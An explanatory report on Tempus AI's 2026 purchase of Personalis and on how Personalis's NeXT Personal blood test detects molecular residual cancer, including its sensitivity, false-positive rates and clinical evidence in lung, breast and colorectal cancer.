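# Tempus AI's Acquisition of Personalis

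## What did Tempus buy, and from whom?

On July 20, 2026, Tempus AI, a Chicago company that sequences tumors and sells medical data and software, agreed to buy Personalis, a California company that makes a blood test for traces of cancer left after treatment. The deal closed on December 1. The price was $16.25 a share. That put Personalis's enterprise value (the value of its shares plus its debt minus its cash) at $1.5 billion, not counting the stake Tempus already held, according to *Tempus finds time right for $1.5B Personalis MRD grab* (Osborne, 2026). Tempus paid about $600 million in cash and the rest in its own shares, according to *Tempus closes $1.5B Personalis acquisition* (secwatch.observer, 2026).

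Personalis was a listed company, so the sellers were its shareholders. One of them was the drug maker Merck. On the day the companies signed the merger agreement, Merck promised to vote for the merger, according to Tempus AI's *Form S-4 Registration Statement* (2026), which described the deal to Personalis shareholders. Tempus was also a shareholder. According to Fierce Biotech, it had invested in Personalis as part of a 2023 partnership, in which it also began to market Personalis's test. Tempus had therefore been selling the test for more than two years when it offered to buy the company.

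### The buyer

Eric Lefkofsky, who had earlier co-founded the discount-coupon company Groupon, founded Tempus in 2015. He is still its chief executive and chairman, and he controls the company through a class of shares with extra votes. Tempus was called Tempus Labs until late 2023, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in 2024. Its directors include Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on gene editing, and Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration. Earnings Feed's *Tempus AI, Inc* lists both as insiders.

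Tempus has two businesses. The larger one, Diagnostics, runs laboratories that read the DNA in patients' tissue or blood and send reports to their doctors. The smaller one, Data and Applications, combines Tempus's test results with patients' medical records, removes the names, and licenses the data to drug companies that want to know, for example, which patients respond to which treatment. It also sells software.

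According to 1stOncology's *Tempus Reports Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), Tempus had revenue of $382.5 million in the second quarter of 2026. Diagnostics, its laboratory testing business, brought in $289.3 million, about three quarters of the total, and Data and Applications brought in $93.2 million. The data business was growing faster, at 28% a year compared with 20% for Diagnostics, and it led the growth in gross profit.

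Diagnostics has two main parts, cancer testing and hereditary testing. In cancer testing, Tempus sequences tumors. Hereditary testing shows whether a person was born with a gene variant that raises the risk of cancer, and Tempus acquired that business in 2025 when it bought Ambry Genetics. In the third quarter of 2025, Tempus reported $139.5 million of revenue from cancer testing and $102.6 million from hereditary testing. Hereditary revenue was up by almost a third from a year earlier, counting Ambry as part of Tempus in both years. By the second quarter of 2026, hereditary growth had dropped to 5%, while the number of cancer tests rose by 31%. Lefkofsky acknowledged the slowdown in Tempus' *Q2 Earnings 2026* (2026), a letter to investors, and wrote that faster growth in tests for choosing a treatment had offset it.

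Tempus has lost money for most of its life, including $80 million in the third quarter of 2025. But it earned $5.6 million in the second quarter of 2026, and on November 2 it published third-quarter figures that Doepke (2026), in *AKTIONÄR-Tipp Tempus AI*, described as in the black. Third-quarter revenue was $411.5 million, up 23.1% from a year earlier. Wilder (2026), in *Tempus AI (NASDAQ:TEM) Shares Break Above Fifty Day Moving Average*, put earnings at $0.07 a share but did not specify whether that figure excludes items such as stock pay. It is too early to call Tempus profitable, because the analysts in Wilder's article still expected a loss of $1.20 a share for the full year.

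### The company it bought

Personalis is far smaller than Tempus. A group that included several Stanford University scientists founded it in 2011, and it went public on Nasdaq in 2019. Its headquarters and laboratory are in Fremont, California, and Christopher Hall was its chief executive at the time of the deal. Its customers are drug companies, which pay it to sequence tumors from patients in their research and clinical trials, and doctors, who order NeXT Personal Dx, the blood test that Tempus wanted.

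Personalis had preliminary revenue of $22.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, about one seventeenth of Tempus's revenue for the same period. It delivered 10,384 tests to doctors and their patients that quarter, a third more than in the previous one. Most of those orders came through Tempus's salespeople. According to MedTech Dive, Lefkofsky told investors that Tempus had sold about 9,000 Personalis tests in the quarter.

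Personalis is a small company with modest sales, but it has one fast-growing test that addresses a problem in cancer treatment much older than either company. That problem helps explain why Tempus would spend $1.5 billion on Personalis.

### Cancer that a scan cannot show

After a surgeon removes a tumor, a pathologist examines the edges of the removed tissue under a microscope. If the pathologist finds no cancer cells there and a body scan shows nothing unusual, the patient may well be cured. But some of these patients relapse months or years later, often in an organ far from the original tumor.

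The reason is that scans can't show very small tumors. Doctors can usually see a growth on a scan once it is between a few millimeters and a centimeter across, and a one-centimeter tumor already contains roughly a hundred million to a billion cells. Long before the operation, a few cells may have broken away, traveled through the blood or lymph vessels, and settled in the liver, lungs or bones. A cluster of a few thousand cells there doesn't show up on a scan or cause symptoms, and it can go years without growing.

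Molecular residual disease, or MRD, is cancer that remains after treatment and shows up only as molecular traces. (Some sources, including Fierce Biotech, call it "minimal residual disease".) Without a way to detect it, doctors estimate a patient's risk of relapse from how often tumors of the same type, size and spread came back in past patients. If the risk is high enough, they offer chemotherapy or another drug after surgery to everyone in that group. Some of those people were already cured and get side effects without any benefit. In a group with a lower risk, doctors may offer no further treatment, but a minority of patients relapse and might have wanted it.

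The molecular traces come from dying cells. Cells die all the time, even in healthy people, and their DNA breaks into fragments, some of which end up in the blood. These fragments, most of them under 200 letters of genetic code long, are called cell-free DNA. Most cell-free DNA comes from ordinary blood cells, but when a person has cancer, some also comes from dying tumor cells. That portion is called circulating tumor DNA, or ctDNA. A laboratory can tell it apart from the rest because it carries mutations that the patient's healthy cells lack.

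These fragments are useful after surgery for two reasons. First, a mutation from the tumor is evidence of the tumor rather than of an infection or a healing wound. Second, the body clears cell-free DNA from the blood within hours, so fragments found a month after the operation must have come from cells still in the body, not from the tumor the surgeon removed.

The difficulty is that there may be very little ctDNA to detect. In advanced cancer, it can make up several percent of the cell-free DNA in the blood, or much more. After an operation, it may be a few parts per million (ppm), meaning a few tumor-derived fragments per million fragments of cell-free DNA, and a single tube of blood may by chance contain none. Tumors also differ in how much DNA they release. A negative result can therefore mean either that the cancer is gone or that there was too little ctDNA to detect. Makers of these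 tests compete largely on how small an amount they can detect.

### Four uses for a blood test

Companies sell blood tests for cancer for four different purposes, and the word "liquid biopsy" covers all of them, which causes some confusion.

Screening is for people who have no diagnosis. The laboratory has no tumor to compare with, so it must look for general signs of cancer. Because nearly everyone it tests is healthy, even a low rate of false alarms will send many people for needless follow-up. Much of the industry's recent excitement has been about screening. MedTech Dive pointed to a colon cancer blood test from Guardant, which the insurer UnitedHealth had agreed to cover, and to a large study of a similar test by Freenome.

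Tests for choosing a drug are for patients known to have cancer, usually at an advanced stage. Certain drugs work only against tumors with a particular mutation, so the laboratory checks a long list of genes and reports any mutation that has a matching drug. It can test a piece of the tumor or, where tissue is scarce, ctDNA from blood. Lefkofsky calls this business both "therapy selection" and "CGP" (comprehensive genomic profiling) in his letter.

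Doctors test for MRD after treatment that was meant to cure, to learn whether any cancer remains. The result could affect whether they give more treatment. To watch for relapse, they repeat the blood test every few months for years, hoping to detect a returning cancer before it causes symptoms or shows on a scan. The same tests can also help track how well a treatment is working, since ctDNA should fall as tumor cells disappear.

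Tempus's hereditary tests fall outside all four uses because they examine the DNA a person was born with, not a tumor's DNA. Tempus was already strong in choosing drugs, but its own test for finding MRD and watching for relapse was tumor-naive, meaning that it looks for general signs of cancer in the blood without first sequencing the patient's tumor. NeXT Personal is tumor-informed. Personalis sequences the patient's tumor, identifies its mutations, and builds a test for that patient that searches only for those mutations.

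A tumor-naive test needs no tissue, and a doctor can order it at any time without waiting weeks for a personal test to be built. A tumor-informed test makes it easier to tell a real trace of cancer from background noise, because the laboratory knows in advance what to look for. Doctors have lately leaned towards tumor-informed tests. Lefkofsky told investors that the market had "shifted pretty dramatically" to them over several quarters, although he said that Tempus would keep investing in its tumor-naive tests. He had an interest in defending the deal, but his account fits the growth in Personalis's volumes.

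The purchase gives Tempus ownership of a kind of MRD test it had been selling for another company. It adds nothing in screening, because the test starts from a tumor and so can't be used for people who haven't had one diagnosed.

### From diagnosis to monitoring

A hypothetical patient's care shows how the companies' tests fit together. A biopsy has just confirmed that a 56-year-old woman has breast cancer. Because her mother also had the disease, her doctor orders a hereditary test from Ambry, the Tempus subsidiary. If she carries a harmful variant in a gene such as *BRCA1*, she may choose more extensive surgery, and her sister and daughter may want the test as well.

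After her operation, the hospital preserves a piece of the tumor, and her doctor orders NeXT Personal Dx. Personalis's laboratory in Fremont receives a sample of the tumor and a tube of her blood, whose healthy cells supply her normal DNA for comparison. The laboratory sequences both, identifies the cancer's mutations from the differences, and uses them to design her test. This takes some weeks, but she needs time to heal before the test anyway, because surgery damages healthy tissue, which releases a lot of ordinary cell-free DNA into the blood and makes the tumor's share harder to find.

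The laboratory then makes its first measurement. If it finds ctDNA, she very probably still has cancer somewhere, and she and her doctor have to discuss what to do about it when scans show no growth to target. If it finds none, she has the treatment her doctors would normally recommend for a tumor like hers, then gives blood every three to six months. These later tests are simpler for her because Personalis already has the design and needs only a new tube of blood.

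Two years later, a sample comes back positive. Her next two scans are clear, but the third shows a spot on her liver, and a second biopsy confirms that the cancer has returned. To choose a drug, her doctor sends the new tissue to Tempus for sequencing, because a tumor can acquire new mutations over time. Tempus reports a mutation in the gene *PIK3CA*, for which drugs exist. She starts on one of them, and her doctor keeps ordering the Personalis test to see whether her ctDNA falls.

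Until December 1, 2026, two separate companies would have handled these samples, although the same Tempus salesperson might well have sold her doctor both tests.

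## How does the test find traces of cancer in blood?

Personalis builds NeXT Personal once for each patient by sequencing two whole genomes and making a set of chemicals for that patient. The laboratory then runs the test on each of the patient's blood samples, where it has to find a few tumor fragments among millions of ordinary ones.

*Analytical validation of NeXT Personal®, an ultra-sensitive personalized circulating tumor DNA assay* (Northcott, Bartha and colleagues, 2024) describes both steps and reports how well they work. The researchers all worked at Personalis, so the figures are the company's own. *Ultrasensitive ctDNA detection for preoperative disease stratification in early-stage lung adenocarcinoma* (Black, Bartha and colleagues, 2025) adds detail from the test's use in TRACERx, a British lung cancer study.

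### Building the test

Hospitals usually preserve tumor tissue in formaldehyde and set it in a block of wax. A pathologist examines a thin slice of the block and estimates how much of it is tumor, since the tissue also contains blood vessels, immune cells and other healthy material. At least a fifth of the cells must be tumor cells. Technicians scrape away healthy areas if doing so would raise that share. They then extract DNA from the tissue and, separately, from the patient's white blood cells.

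The laboratory sequences both genomes, reading each position at least 30 times on average. Software then lists the positions where the tumor differs from the blood cells. This comparison removes the millions of variants that the patient inherited, as well as mutations that come from the blood itself. As people age, some of their blood-forming stem cells acquire mutations and multiply, a process called clonal hematopoiesis. These mutations turn up in plasma, the liquid part of blood, where a laboratory could mistake them for cancer.

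The list of differences is still long. It had up to 100,000 entries for more than half of the 118 tumors that Northcott and colleagues processed, and more for the others. The software discards any mutation that appears in less than 10% of the tumor's DNA at that position, because a rare mutation may exist in only one part of the tumor and be missing from the cells that spread. The software also discards regions of the genome that are hard to read, such as those where the same few letters repeat.

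The software then ranks the remaining mutations. A mutation ranks high if it is common in the tumor and sequencing rarely produces the same change by mistake. Some letter changes arise by mistake much more often than others, and Personalis estimated the rate for each from the plasma of more than 200 healthy people. About 1,800 of the top mutations go into the patient's panel, the set of positions that the test will check, but some tumors don't have that many usable mutations. In the validation study, nearly half of the panels reached about 1,800, and 70% had more than 1,000, but almost 15% had 500 or fewer.

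Most of these mutations have no known role in the cancer, but the test can still use them because it only needs them to recognize DNA from the tumor. In a typical panel in Black and colleagues' study, about 98% of the mutations lay outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. Personalis therefore sequences the whole genome. Protein-coding DNA makes up only 1% to 2% of it, so a laboratory that sequences just that part has far fewer mutations to choose from.

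For each chosen mutation, Personalis orders probes, short strands of DNA that bind to fragments from the mutation's position. The panel also covers 43 common inherited variants, which the laboratory uses to check that the blood and the tumor came from the same person. In 5 of the 118 sets of samples that Northcott and colleagues bought from suppliers, the plasma didn't match the tissue. Before using a new panel on the patient, the laboratory tries it on plasma from an unrelated healthy person and excludes any position where the mutation seems to appear.

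### From a blood sample to a result

The collection kit holds two kinds of tube, according to a guide for clinics from Tempus (2025). One contains EDTA, which stops blood from clotting. The other, made by Streck, contains a preservative that keeps white blood cells from bursting. Burst cells would release their own DNA and dilute the tumor DNA.

The laboratory spins the blood to separate the plasma, then extracts cell-free DNA from up to 4.1 milliliters of plasma, which can be obtained from about 8 milliliters of blood. The amount of DNA varies widely between patients, and ranged from 3.4 to 420 nanograms (billionths of a gram) in the validation study. The test uses 2 to 30 nanograms, most often about 15.

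Technicians copy the fragments many times, add the probes, and wash away whatever the probes don't hold. They then sequence the rest deeply enough to read many copies of each original fragment. They need the repetition because both copying and reading introduce mistakes, and a one-letter mistake can look like a mutation.

Software groups the reads that come from the same original fragment and compares them. If the original carried a mutation, nearly all its copies should carry it. If only one copy in ten does, the change almost certainly arose in the laboratory, and the software discards it. The software then counts each original fragment once, however many copies were made. Personalis calls its noise-removal system NeXT SENSE and keeps the details secret.

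The software calculates a result in ppm by dividing the number of fragments that carry a tracked mutation by the number of all fragments that cover the tracked positions. A few errors always remain after filtering, so a result above zero does not prove that the patient has cancer. The software therefore estimates how many false mutant fragments to expect in the sample. It then uses the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare and independent events, to calculate the probability that errors alone would produce a count at least as high as the one observed. If that probability is below 1 in 1,000, the result is positive. The doctor receives the positive or negative result and the ppm figure.

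The first result takes about four to five weeks, according to a Personalis brochure for lung cancer patients. Later results come 10 to 15 days after the blood arrives.

### Why 1,800 mutations work better than 16

Very small amounts of ctDNA are hard to detect mainly because a blood sample may not contain the fragment the laboratory is looking for. One copy of the human genome weighs about 3.3 trillionths of a gram, so 30 nanograms of cell-free DNA contains about 9,000 copies. If one fragment in a million carries a tumor mutation and the laboratory tracks a single mutation, it has about 9,000 fragments to check at that position, and on average 0.009 of them will be mutant. More than 99 out of 100 such samples will contain no mutant fragment for even better sequencing to detect.

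Tracking a second mutation gives the laboratory another 9,000 fragments to check. The fragments are so short that two positions far apart in the genome are on different fragments, and each fragment has its own chance of coming from the tumor. With N genome copies and V tracked mutations, there are N × V fragments to check.

Let f be the tumor fraction, here the share of those fragments that carry a mutation. Each fragment is normal with probability 1 − f, so the chance that all of them are normal is (1 − f) multiplied by itself N × V times. When f is small, this is very close to exp(−N × V × f). The chance of catching at least one mutant fragment is therefore:

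P ≈ 1 − exp(−N × V × f)

The table gives the results for N = 9,000. Signatera, a rival test that many studies have used, tracks 16 mutations, according to the 2026 review *Circulating Tumor DNA-Guided Adjuvant and Post-Adjuvant Therapy in Resected Colorectal Cancer*.

| Mutations tracked | Tumor fraction | Mutant fragments expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 ppm | 1.44 | 76% |
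| 16 | 1 ppm | 0.144 | 13% |
| 1,800 | 10 ppm | 162 | almost 100% |
| 1,800 | 1 ppm | 16.2 | almost 100% |

At 1 ppm, 87 out of 100 samples would contain no fragment with any of the 16 mutations. A laboratory tracking only 16 mutations would need about 112 times as much DNA to have the same chance of finding a mutated fragment as one tracking 1,800, which would mean drawing most of a liter of blood.

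A rival test, Oncodetect, has since also increased the number of mutations it tracks, from up to 200 to up to 5,000, according to OncLive's *Whole Genome Oncodetect MRD Test Is Now Available for Solid Tumors* (2026). In a study of colorectal cancer, the new version detected 72.2% of recurrences and the old one 42.2%, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *WGS Oncodetect showed higher recurrence sensitivity than WES Oncodetect in colorectal cancer* (2026). That fits the formula, although other changes between the two versions may have contributed.

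The formula gives a best case, and real tests do worse for several reasons. Most samples have closer to 15 nanograms of DNA than 30, which halves N. Some fragments are lost during copying, and the probes miss others. Many tumors don't have 1,800 usable mutations. A mutation also usually sits on only one of a cell's two copies of a chromosome, so if 10 ppm of the DNA comes from the tumor, only about 5 ppm of the fragments at a tracked position will be mutant. (Personalis counts mutant fragments directly, so its published limits already allow for this.)

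One mutant fragment isn't enough for a positive result, because errors can produce false ones. Suppose a sample has 15 nanograms of DNA, or about 4,500 genome copies, and a third of the fragments survive the process. With 1,800 mutations to look for, the laboratory has 2.7 million fragments to check. Suppose also that errors produce an average of half a false mutant fragment per sample. Errors alone would then produce four or more about 0.18% of the time, which is above the 1-in-1,000 limit on false positives, and five or more about 0.02% of the time. The laboratory must therefore find at least five mutant fragments to call the result positive.

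At 1 ppm, this sample would contain an average of 2.7 real mutant fragments. Real fragments and errors together would total five or more only about 22% of the time, far below the near-certainty in the table. At 3.45 ppm, they would reach that total about 97% of the time. The survival and error rates are assumptions, but the result is close to what Personalis found in its laboratory.

### What Personalis measured

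An analytical validation checks whether a laboratory measures a sample correctly, not whether the result predicts anything about the patient. To make samples with known concentrations of cancer DNA, Northcott and colleagues diluted DNA from a breast cancer cell line with DNA from the same patient's normal cells. They prepared seven mixtures of between 0.8 and 8.2 ppm and ran the test 70 times.

The limit of detection is the level at which the test would be positive 95% of the time. It was 1.80 ppm with one batch of chemicals and 3.45 ppm with another, and the researchers reported the worse figure. The detection threshold, which is the signal a sample must reach to count as positive, averaged 1.67 ppm.

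For reliable detection, 3.45 parts per million (ppm) is the better figure, but marketing tends to use the lower number. Tempus's product page advertises detection at concentrations "as low as 1.67 parts per million". A sample at that concentration would test positive only about half the time, because random variation would push the measured signal below the threshold about as often as above it.

Even that figure comes from a single panel. Across the panels for the 118 patient samples, the threshold ranged from 1.0 to 12 ppm, with a median of 2.0 ppm. For a patient whose tumor yields a poor panel, the test is much less sensitive than expected from the single-panel figure.

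The test doesn't seem to have become less sensitive outside the validation study. Personalis (2026) reported in April that the median limit of detection in routine use was 1.92 ppm, based on nearly 25,000 plasma samples from 10,000 patients. The trade magazine CLP reported a median of 1.66 ppm for 431 TRACERx patients. Personalis's announcement doesn't define "limit of detection", and its figure is so close to the earlier threshold that it may not be the concentration the test detects 95% of the time. Of the positive results in Personalis's data, 39% were below 100 ppm and 14.6% were below 10 ppm, so a less sensitive test could have missed many of them.

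The test is better at detecting very small amounts of ctDNA than at measuring them. Northcott and colleagues set 10 ppm as the lowest level the test can measure reliably. Above that, they treat a difference of more than 25% between two results as real. A rise from 2 to 4 ppm may be only random variation, and a doctor would need another blood sample to know whether the cancer was growing.

The process rarely failed once the laboratory had suitable samples. After excluding the five mismatched sets, Northcott and colleagues got results from 112 of the remaining 113 and lost the other to contamination.

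### False alarms

A false positive can start with damage to a fragment in the tube, before the laboratory copies it. Every copy then carries the same wrong letter, so comparing the copies doesn't reveal the error. A poor panel can also cause a false positive, if the filters missed an inherited variant or a blood-cell mutation and the software treats it as a tumor mutation. Personalis also warns in its consent information that contaminated or mislabeled samples can give inaccurate results.

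To find out how often false positives occur, Northcott and colleagues used each of the 118 patient panels to test the blood of a different healthy donor. None came back positive, a specificity of 100%, but with so few samples the true figure could be as low as 96.8%. An earlier company study, Personalis' *NeXT Personal® delivers 1-3 PPM analytical sensitivity and 99.98% analytical specificity* (2023), did the same with 205 pairs and also found no false positives, giving a lower bound of 98.2%.

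Neither study was large enough to show that the test meets its specificity target of 99.9%, so the company ran simulations. Its software replaced the positions on each panel with nearby ones where the tumor had no mutation, then rescored the existing sequencing data. In the 2023 study, 7 of 40,600 simulated panels gave false positives, a specificity of 99.98%. Northcott and colleagues got 4 false positives in 23,600, also 99.98%. They also tried shuffling positions between panels, which gave 31 false positives in 23,600. They reported this as 99.95%, but it works out to 99.87%, just short of the target.

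The simulations reuse the blood of a few hundred donors, so they can't replace testing more people. If a patient's inherited variant or blood-cell mutation gets onto the panel by mistake, it will cause a false positive in that patient's blood but probably not in a donor's, so the donor studies can miss this error. Only studies that follow patients can show how often it happens.

Even a low false-positive rate adds up because patients take the test repeatedly. The 2023 study calculated that over ten tests, about a third of patients without cancer would get at least one false positive if the specificity were 96%, and about a tenth would if it were 99%. Personalis put the figure for 99.98% specificity at zero, but it is about 1 in 500. These calculations assume that the tests are independent, but a blood-cell mutation on the panel could produce a false positive every time.

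Personalis could make the test more sensitive by lowering the threshold, but that would cause more false alarms. In the example with 2.7 million fragments, if the laboratory required three mutant fragments for a positive result instead of five, it would detect 62% of samples at 1 ppm, up from 22%. But the false positive rate would rise from about 0.02% to 1.4%, and over ten tests almost 14% of patients without cancer would get at least one false alarm. To make the test more sensitive without causing more false alarms, the laboratory has to check more fragments or make fewer errors, which is why Personalis puts so much work into choosing mutations and removing noise.

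### Testing without the tumor

Tempus launched its own test, xM, in January 2024 for research on colorectal cancer (Rani, 2024, *Tempus launches MRD assay for colorectal cancer research*). xM takes a different, tumor-naive approach, so it looks for features that many colorectal cancers share.

One of these is methylation, in which cells attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA. The tags help control which genes are active. Cancer cells carry them in different places from healthy cells, and the abnormal pattern is similar in many patients with the same type of cancer. xM looks for both this pattern and mutations, and its software filters out variants that the patient inherited or that come from blood cells.

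xM's main advantage is convenience. Tempus' *Minimal residual disease (MRD) testing* (2025) explains that xM needs no tissue, so a doctor can order it even if the hospital has used up the tumor sample. xM is also faster than NeXT Personal, which matters when doctors must decide on treatment soon. They usually want to start chemotherapy for colorectal cancer within about two months of surgery, and if they order NeXT Personal late, waiting for the first result could take up half of that time.

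That convenience comes with lower sensitivity. According to the 2026 review of colorectal cancer, tumor-naive tests that search a fixed list of genes for mutations detect ctDNA at about 1,000 to 2,500 ppm, hundreds of times the limit Personalis reports. xM also uses methylation, but it still missed many relapses. In patients with stage II or III colorectal cancer, Tempus (2024) reported a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 94% four weeks after surgery, meaning that the test detected ctDNA in about half of the patients whose cancer came back.

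xM's 94% and NeXT Personal's 99.9% are not directly comparable. The xM figure comes from cancer patients and depends on whether they relapsed, while NeXT Personal's comes from healthy donors and reflects only how often the laboratory reports ctDNA that isn't there. A fair comparison would require running both tests on blood from the same patients.

xM also works only for colorectal cancer, because other cancers have different methylation patterns. NeXT Personal can cover most solid tumors with one method, since each panel comes from the patient's own cancer. When the two companies began working together in November 2023, Lefkofsky described NeXT Personal as a complement to Tempus's tumor-naive strategy in a joint announcement by Personalis and Tempus. Tempus went on to sell both under the xM name. It isn't alone in wanting both kinds. Natera, which makes Signatera, has developed a tissue-free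 test as well, and Nakamura, Reiter and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a methylation-based, tissue-free MRD assay in colorectal cancer patients*, tested it.

### What a tumor-informed test can miss

NeXT Personal needs usable tumor tissue. A biopsy from deep in the lung may be too small, and drugs given before surgery sometimes destroy the whole tumor, leaving none to send. A 2026 review of lung cancer, *ctDNA-based detection of residual disease*, lists both among the main weaknesses of tumor-informed tests. DNA in tissue stored in wax blocks also breaks down over time. Black and colleagues obtained preserved tissue from 204 patients, and for 64 of them it yielded fewer than 1,000 good mutations or no panel at all. They built new panels for 31 of these patients from frozen tissue. Most hospitals send much fresher samples, so the failure rate in ordinary care should be lower.

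Some tumors also release very little DNA. *New opportunities and challenges for nonshedder tumors*, another review, separates tumors that release almost none from those that release too little for current tests to detect. A more sensitive test can help only with the second group. Black and colleagues tested patients before surgery and found no ctDNA in 18 of the 94 with lung adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer, including 12 of the 28 at stage I, the earliest stage. They found it in all 77 patients with other types of lung cancer. A test that can miss a whole tumor can also miss the few cells that remain after an operation. Repeating the test helps because a growing tumor usually releases more DNA.

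The panel is also fixed, so it can't show new mutations the cancer acquires, including those that make a drug stop working. This seldom hides a relapse, because the returning cells normally keep most of the original mutations. In January 2026, Personalis began offering some doctors an optional add-on, Real-Time Variant Tracker, which looks for new mutations in the same blood sample (Personalis, 2026). It went on general sale in October, according to *Personalis Adds Resistance Mutation Tracking to NeXT Personal Cancer Test* (Corbit, 2026). In the company's data on 10,000 patients, the tracker found resistance mutations or other medically relevant ones in 38% of those who had tested positive for MRD.

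A second, unrelated cancer is harder to detect, because almost none of its mutations will be on the panel. If a woman who has had breast cancer later develops colon cancer, her MRD result can stay negative while the new tumor grows. Personalis therefore tells patients in its brochure that the test doesn't replace regular screening, such as mammograms.

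## Does the test predict relapse, and does acting on it help?

Doctors need to know an MRD test's clinical validity and clinical utility, as well as how little ctDNA it can detect. Clinical validity is how well the result predicts what happens to the patient, and clinical utility is whether patients do better when treatment follows the result. A test can be valid without being useful. For example, if no drug can kill the remaining cancer cells, a patient who tests positive learns of the relapse sooner but still relapses.

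Nearly all the evidence for NeXT Personal is about whether it predicts relapse. That evidence is strongest in lung cancer and more limited in breast and colorectal cancer. To judge whether acting on the result helps patients, doctors have to look at randomized trials of other tests, and only two of the six described below met their main goal.

### Lung cancer

The most detailed studies of NeXT Personal come from TRACERx, a British study of patients who had surgery for non-small cell lung cancer, the most common form of lung cancer. Black and colleagues tested blood drawn from 171 of them before surgery. Among the 94 with adenocarcinoma, five-year survival was 100% for the 18 patients with no detectable ctDNA, 61% for the 38 with lower levels and 49% for the 38 with higher levels.

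Patients with lower levels of ctDNA died at about 11 times the rate of patients with none (a hazard ratio of about 11). But the comparison group had only 18 people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 83, and the true difference could be anywhere from modest to very large.

The result did not extend to other types of lung cancer. All patients with those types had ctDNA before surgery, and higher levels were not clearly linked to a higher risk of relapse. A very sensitive test may detect nearly every tumor before surgery without showing which patients are likely to relapse.

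Blood drawn before surgery also can't show whether any cancer remains afterward. In *Longitudinal ultrasensitive ctDNA monitoring for high-resolution lung cancer risk prediction*, Black, Karasaki and colleagues (2025) later tested 2,994 samples from 431 TRACERx patients, drawn before surgery, after it and during years of follow-up. For the first check after surgery, they used samples from days 10 to 120. James Black told Busch (2026), in *The faintest signal in blood can reveal whether lung cancer is returning*, that samples from the second day had given false positives.

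In that window, the test found ctDNA in 29% of patients. It was positive in 62% of patients who later relapsed (sensitivity) and negative in 93% of those who didn't (specificity).

These three figures imply that about 40% of the patients relapsed. Out of 100 patients, 29 would test positive, and about 25 of those would relapse. The other four may not all be false positives, since chemotherapy after surgery could have cured some of them. Of the 71 who would test negative, about 15 would relapse. A positive result therefore strongly predicts relapse, but a patient with a negative result still has about a one-in-five chance of relapse, which is too high for a doctor to rule out further treatment based on one blood sample.

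Repeated testing catches more relapses, often before a scan does. The median lead time from the first positive blood test to a documented relapse was 158 days, with a range of 0 to 1,732 days (almost five years). Personalis' *New Publication Demonstrates the Importance of NeXT Personal Ultrasensitive Detection* gives medians of about five to nine months, depending on when in the patient's care the test was done. The test performed worst when the cancer came back only in the chest or only in the brain, because such relapses can release very little DNA.

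As a rough comparison, an older TRACERx test that tracked about 200 mutations detected ctDNA within 120 days of surgery in 49% of patients who relapsed, with a median lead time of 119 days, according to the review *Cellular origins and evolutionary dynamics of plasma cfDNA in solid tumors*. The improvement to 62% and 158 days is consistent with a more sensitive test, but the older study had only 197 patients and the two groups may have differed.

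The larger TRACERx study also followed patients during chemotherapy. Those whose ctDNA persisted were more than five times as likely to relapse as those whose ctDNA disappeared, according to Personalis. Testing for ctDNA could therefore help a doctor tell whether a drug is working when there is no visible tumor to measure. The finding doesn't show that switching patients whose ctDNA persists to a different drug would help them survive.

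### Breast, colorectal and advanced cancers

The main recent study in breast cancer, PREDICT-DNA, followed 227 patients at more than 24 US centers. All had triple-negative or HER2-positive cancer, two aggressive types, and received drugs before surgery to shrink the tumor. Personalis reported that patients who still had ctDNA after these drugs were four to nine times as likely to relapse as those who didn't.

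To judge how well such drugs have worked, doctors already have a pathologist check the tissue removed in the operation for surviving cancer. Patients with none tend to do well. In PREDICT-DNA, the blood test predicted relapse better than the pathologist's finding did. Patients without ctDNA had excellent outcomes even when the pathologist found surviving cancer, presumably because the surgeon had removed all of it. This is the best evidence that NeXT Personal adds to what doctors can already learn.

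Personalis also reported that patients with ctDNA in the year after surgery were more than 100 times as likely to relapse as those without it. A ratio that large usually means almost nobody in the comparison group relapsed, so a few more relapses there would shrink it greatly. It shows that the two groups had very different outcomes, but it is a poor guide to any one patient's risk.

VICTORI, led by researchers at the University of British Columbia, is a study of more than 100 patients with operable colorectal cancer. In an interim analysis, repeated testing detected every relapse, according to CLP. BriefGlance's *Personalis Demonstrates Ultrasensitive MRD Detection Across Multiple Cancer Types at ASCO 2026* reports that four weeks after surgery, the test had already detected 82% of the relapses. Both figures look better than those for lung cancer. But a study of this size may have had only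 a few dozen relapses, and patients who were still well at the interim analysis could relapse later despite a negative test.

Personalis has also supported studies that use the test to measure how patients with advanced cancer respond to immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the tumor. Personalis (2025) reported that researchers at the Vall d'Hebron Institute of Oncology in Barcelona could predict outcomes across several cancers from changes in ctDNA. In DARWIN 2, a study of metastatic lung cancer, no patient with a lasting disappearance of ctDNA had progressed after three years, according to Personalis (2026). Patients whose ctDNA never disappeared were five times as likely to progress. Part of that difference may come from how the groups were defined, because a patient must stay well for some time before a disappearance counts as lasting.

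### How much do very small amounts matter?

Many of the test's positive results were at levels too low for older tests to detect reliably. In PREDICT-DNA, 55% of positive results after drug treatment were below 100 ppm. In the larger lung cancer study, Personalis placed 36% to 43% of positive results in what it calls the ultrasensitive range. Before surgery, 32 of the 94 patients with lung adenocarcinoma had ctDNA below 80 ppm, the lowest level at which the older TRACERx test was reliable.

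These weak signals predict relapse, though less strongly than high levels. Black told Busch that patients with low levels after surgery did better than patients with high levels and worse than patients with no ctDNA. The risk rose with every tenfold increase in ctDNA. Even below 10 ppm, lung cancer patients were three times as likely to relapse, according to BriefGlance. If most weak signals were laboratory errors, those patients would have done about as well as the ones who tested negative.

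The number of relapses a rival test would have missed is harder to determine, because researchers have mostly estimated it from the ppm figure instead of running a second test on the same blood. A less sensitive test might still find the same cancer a few months later, once the tumor has grown. In that case, NeXT Personal would give a longer lead time but would not detect more relapses.

Competing tests have also improved. Natera's whole-genome version of Signatera detected 86% to 100% of relapses in distant organs across five cancers, with no false positives, according to *Whole-genome sequencing-based tumor-informed circulating tumor DNA monitoring for early detection of recurrence*. The Personalis studies followed different patients, so nobody can rank the two tests from these figures.

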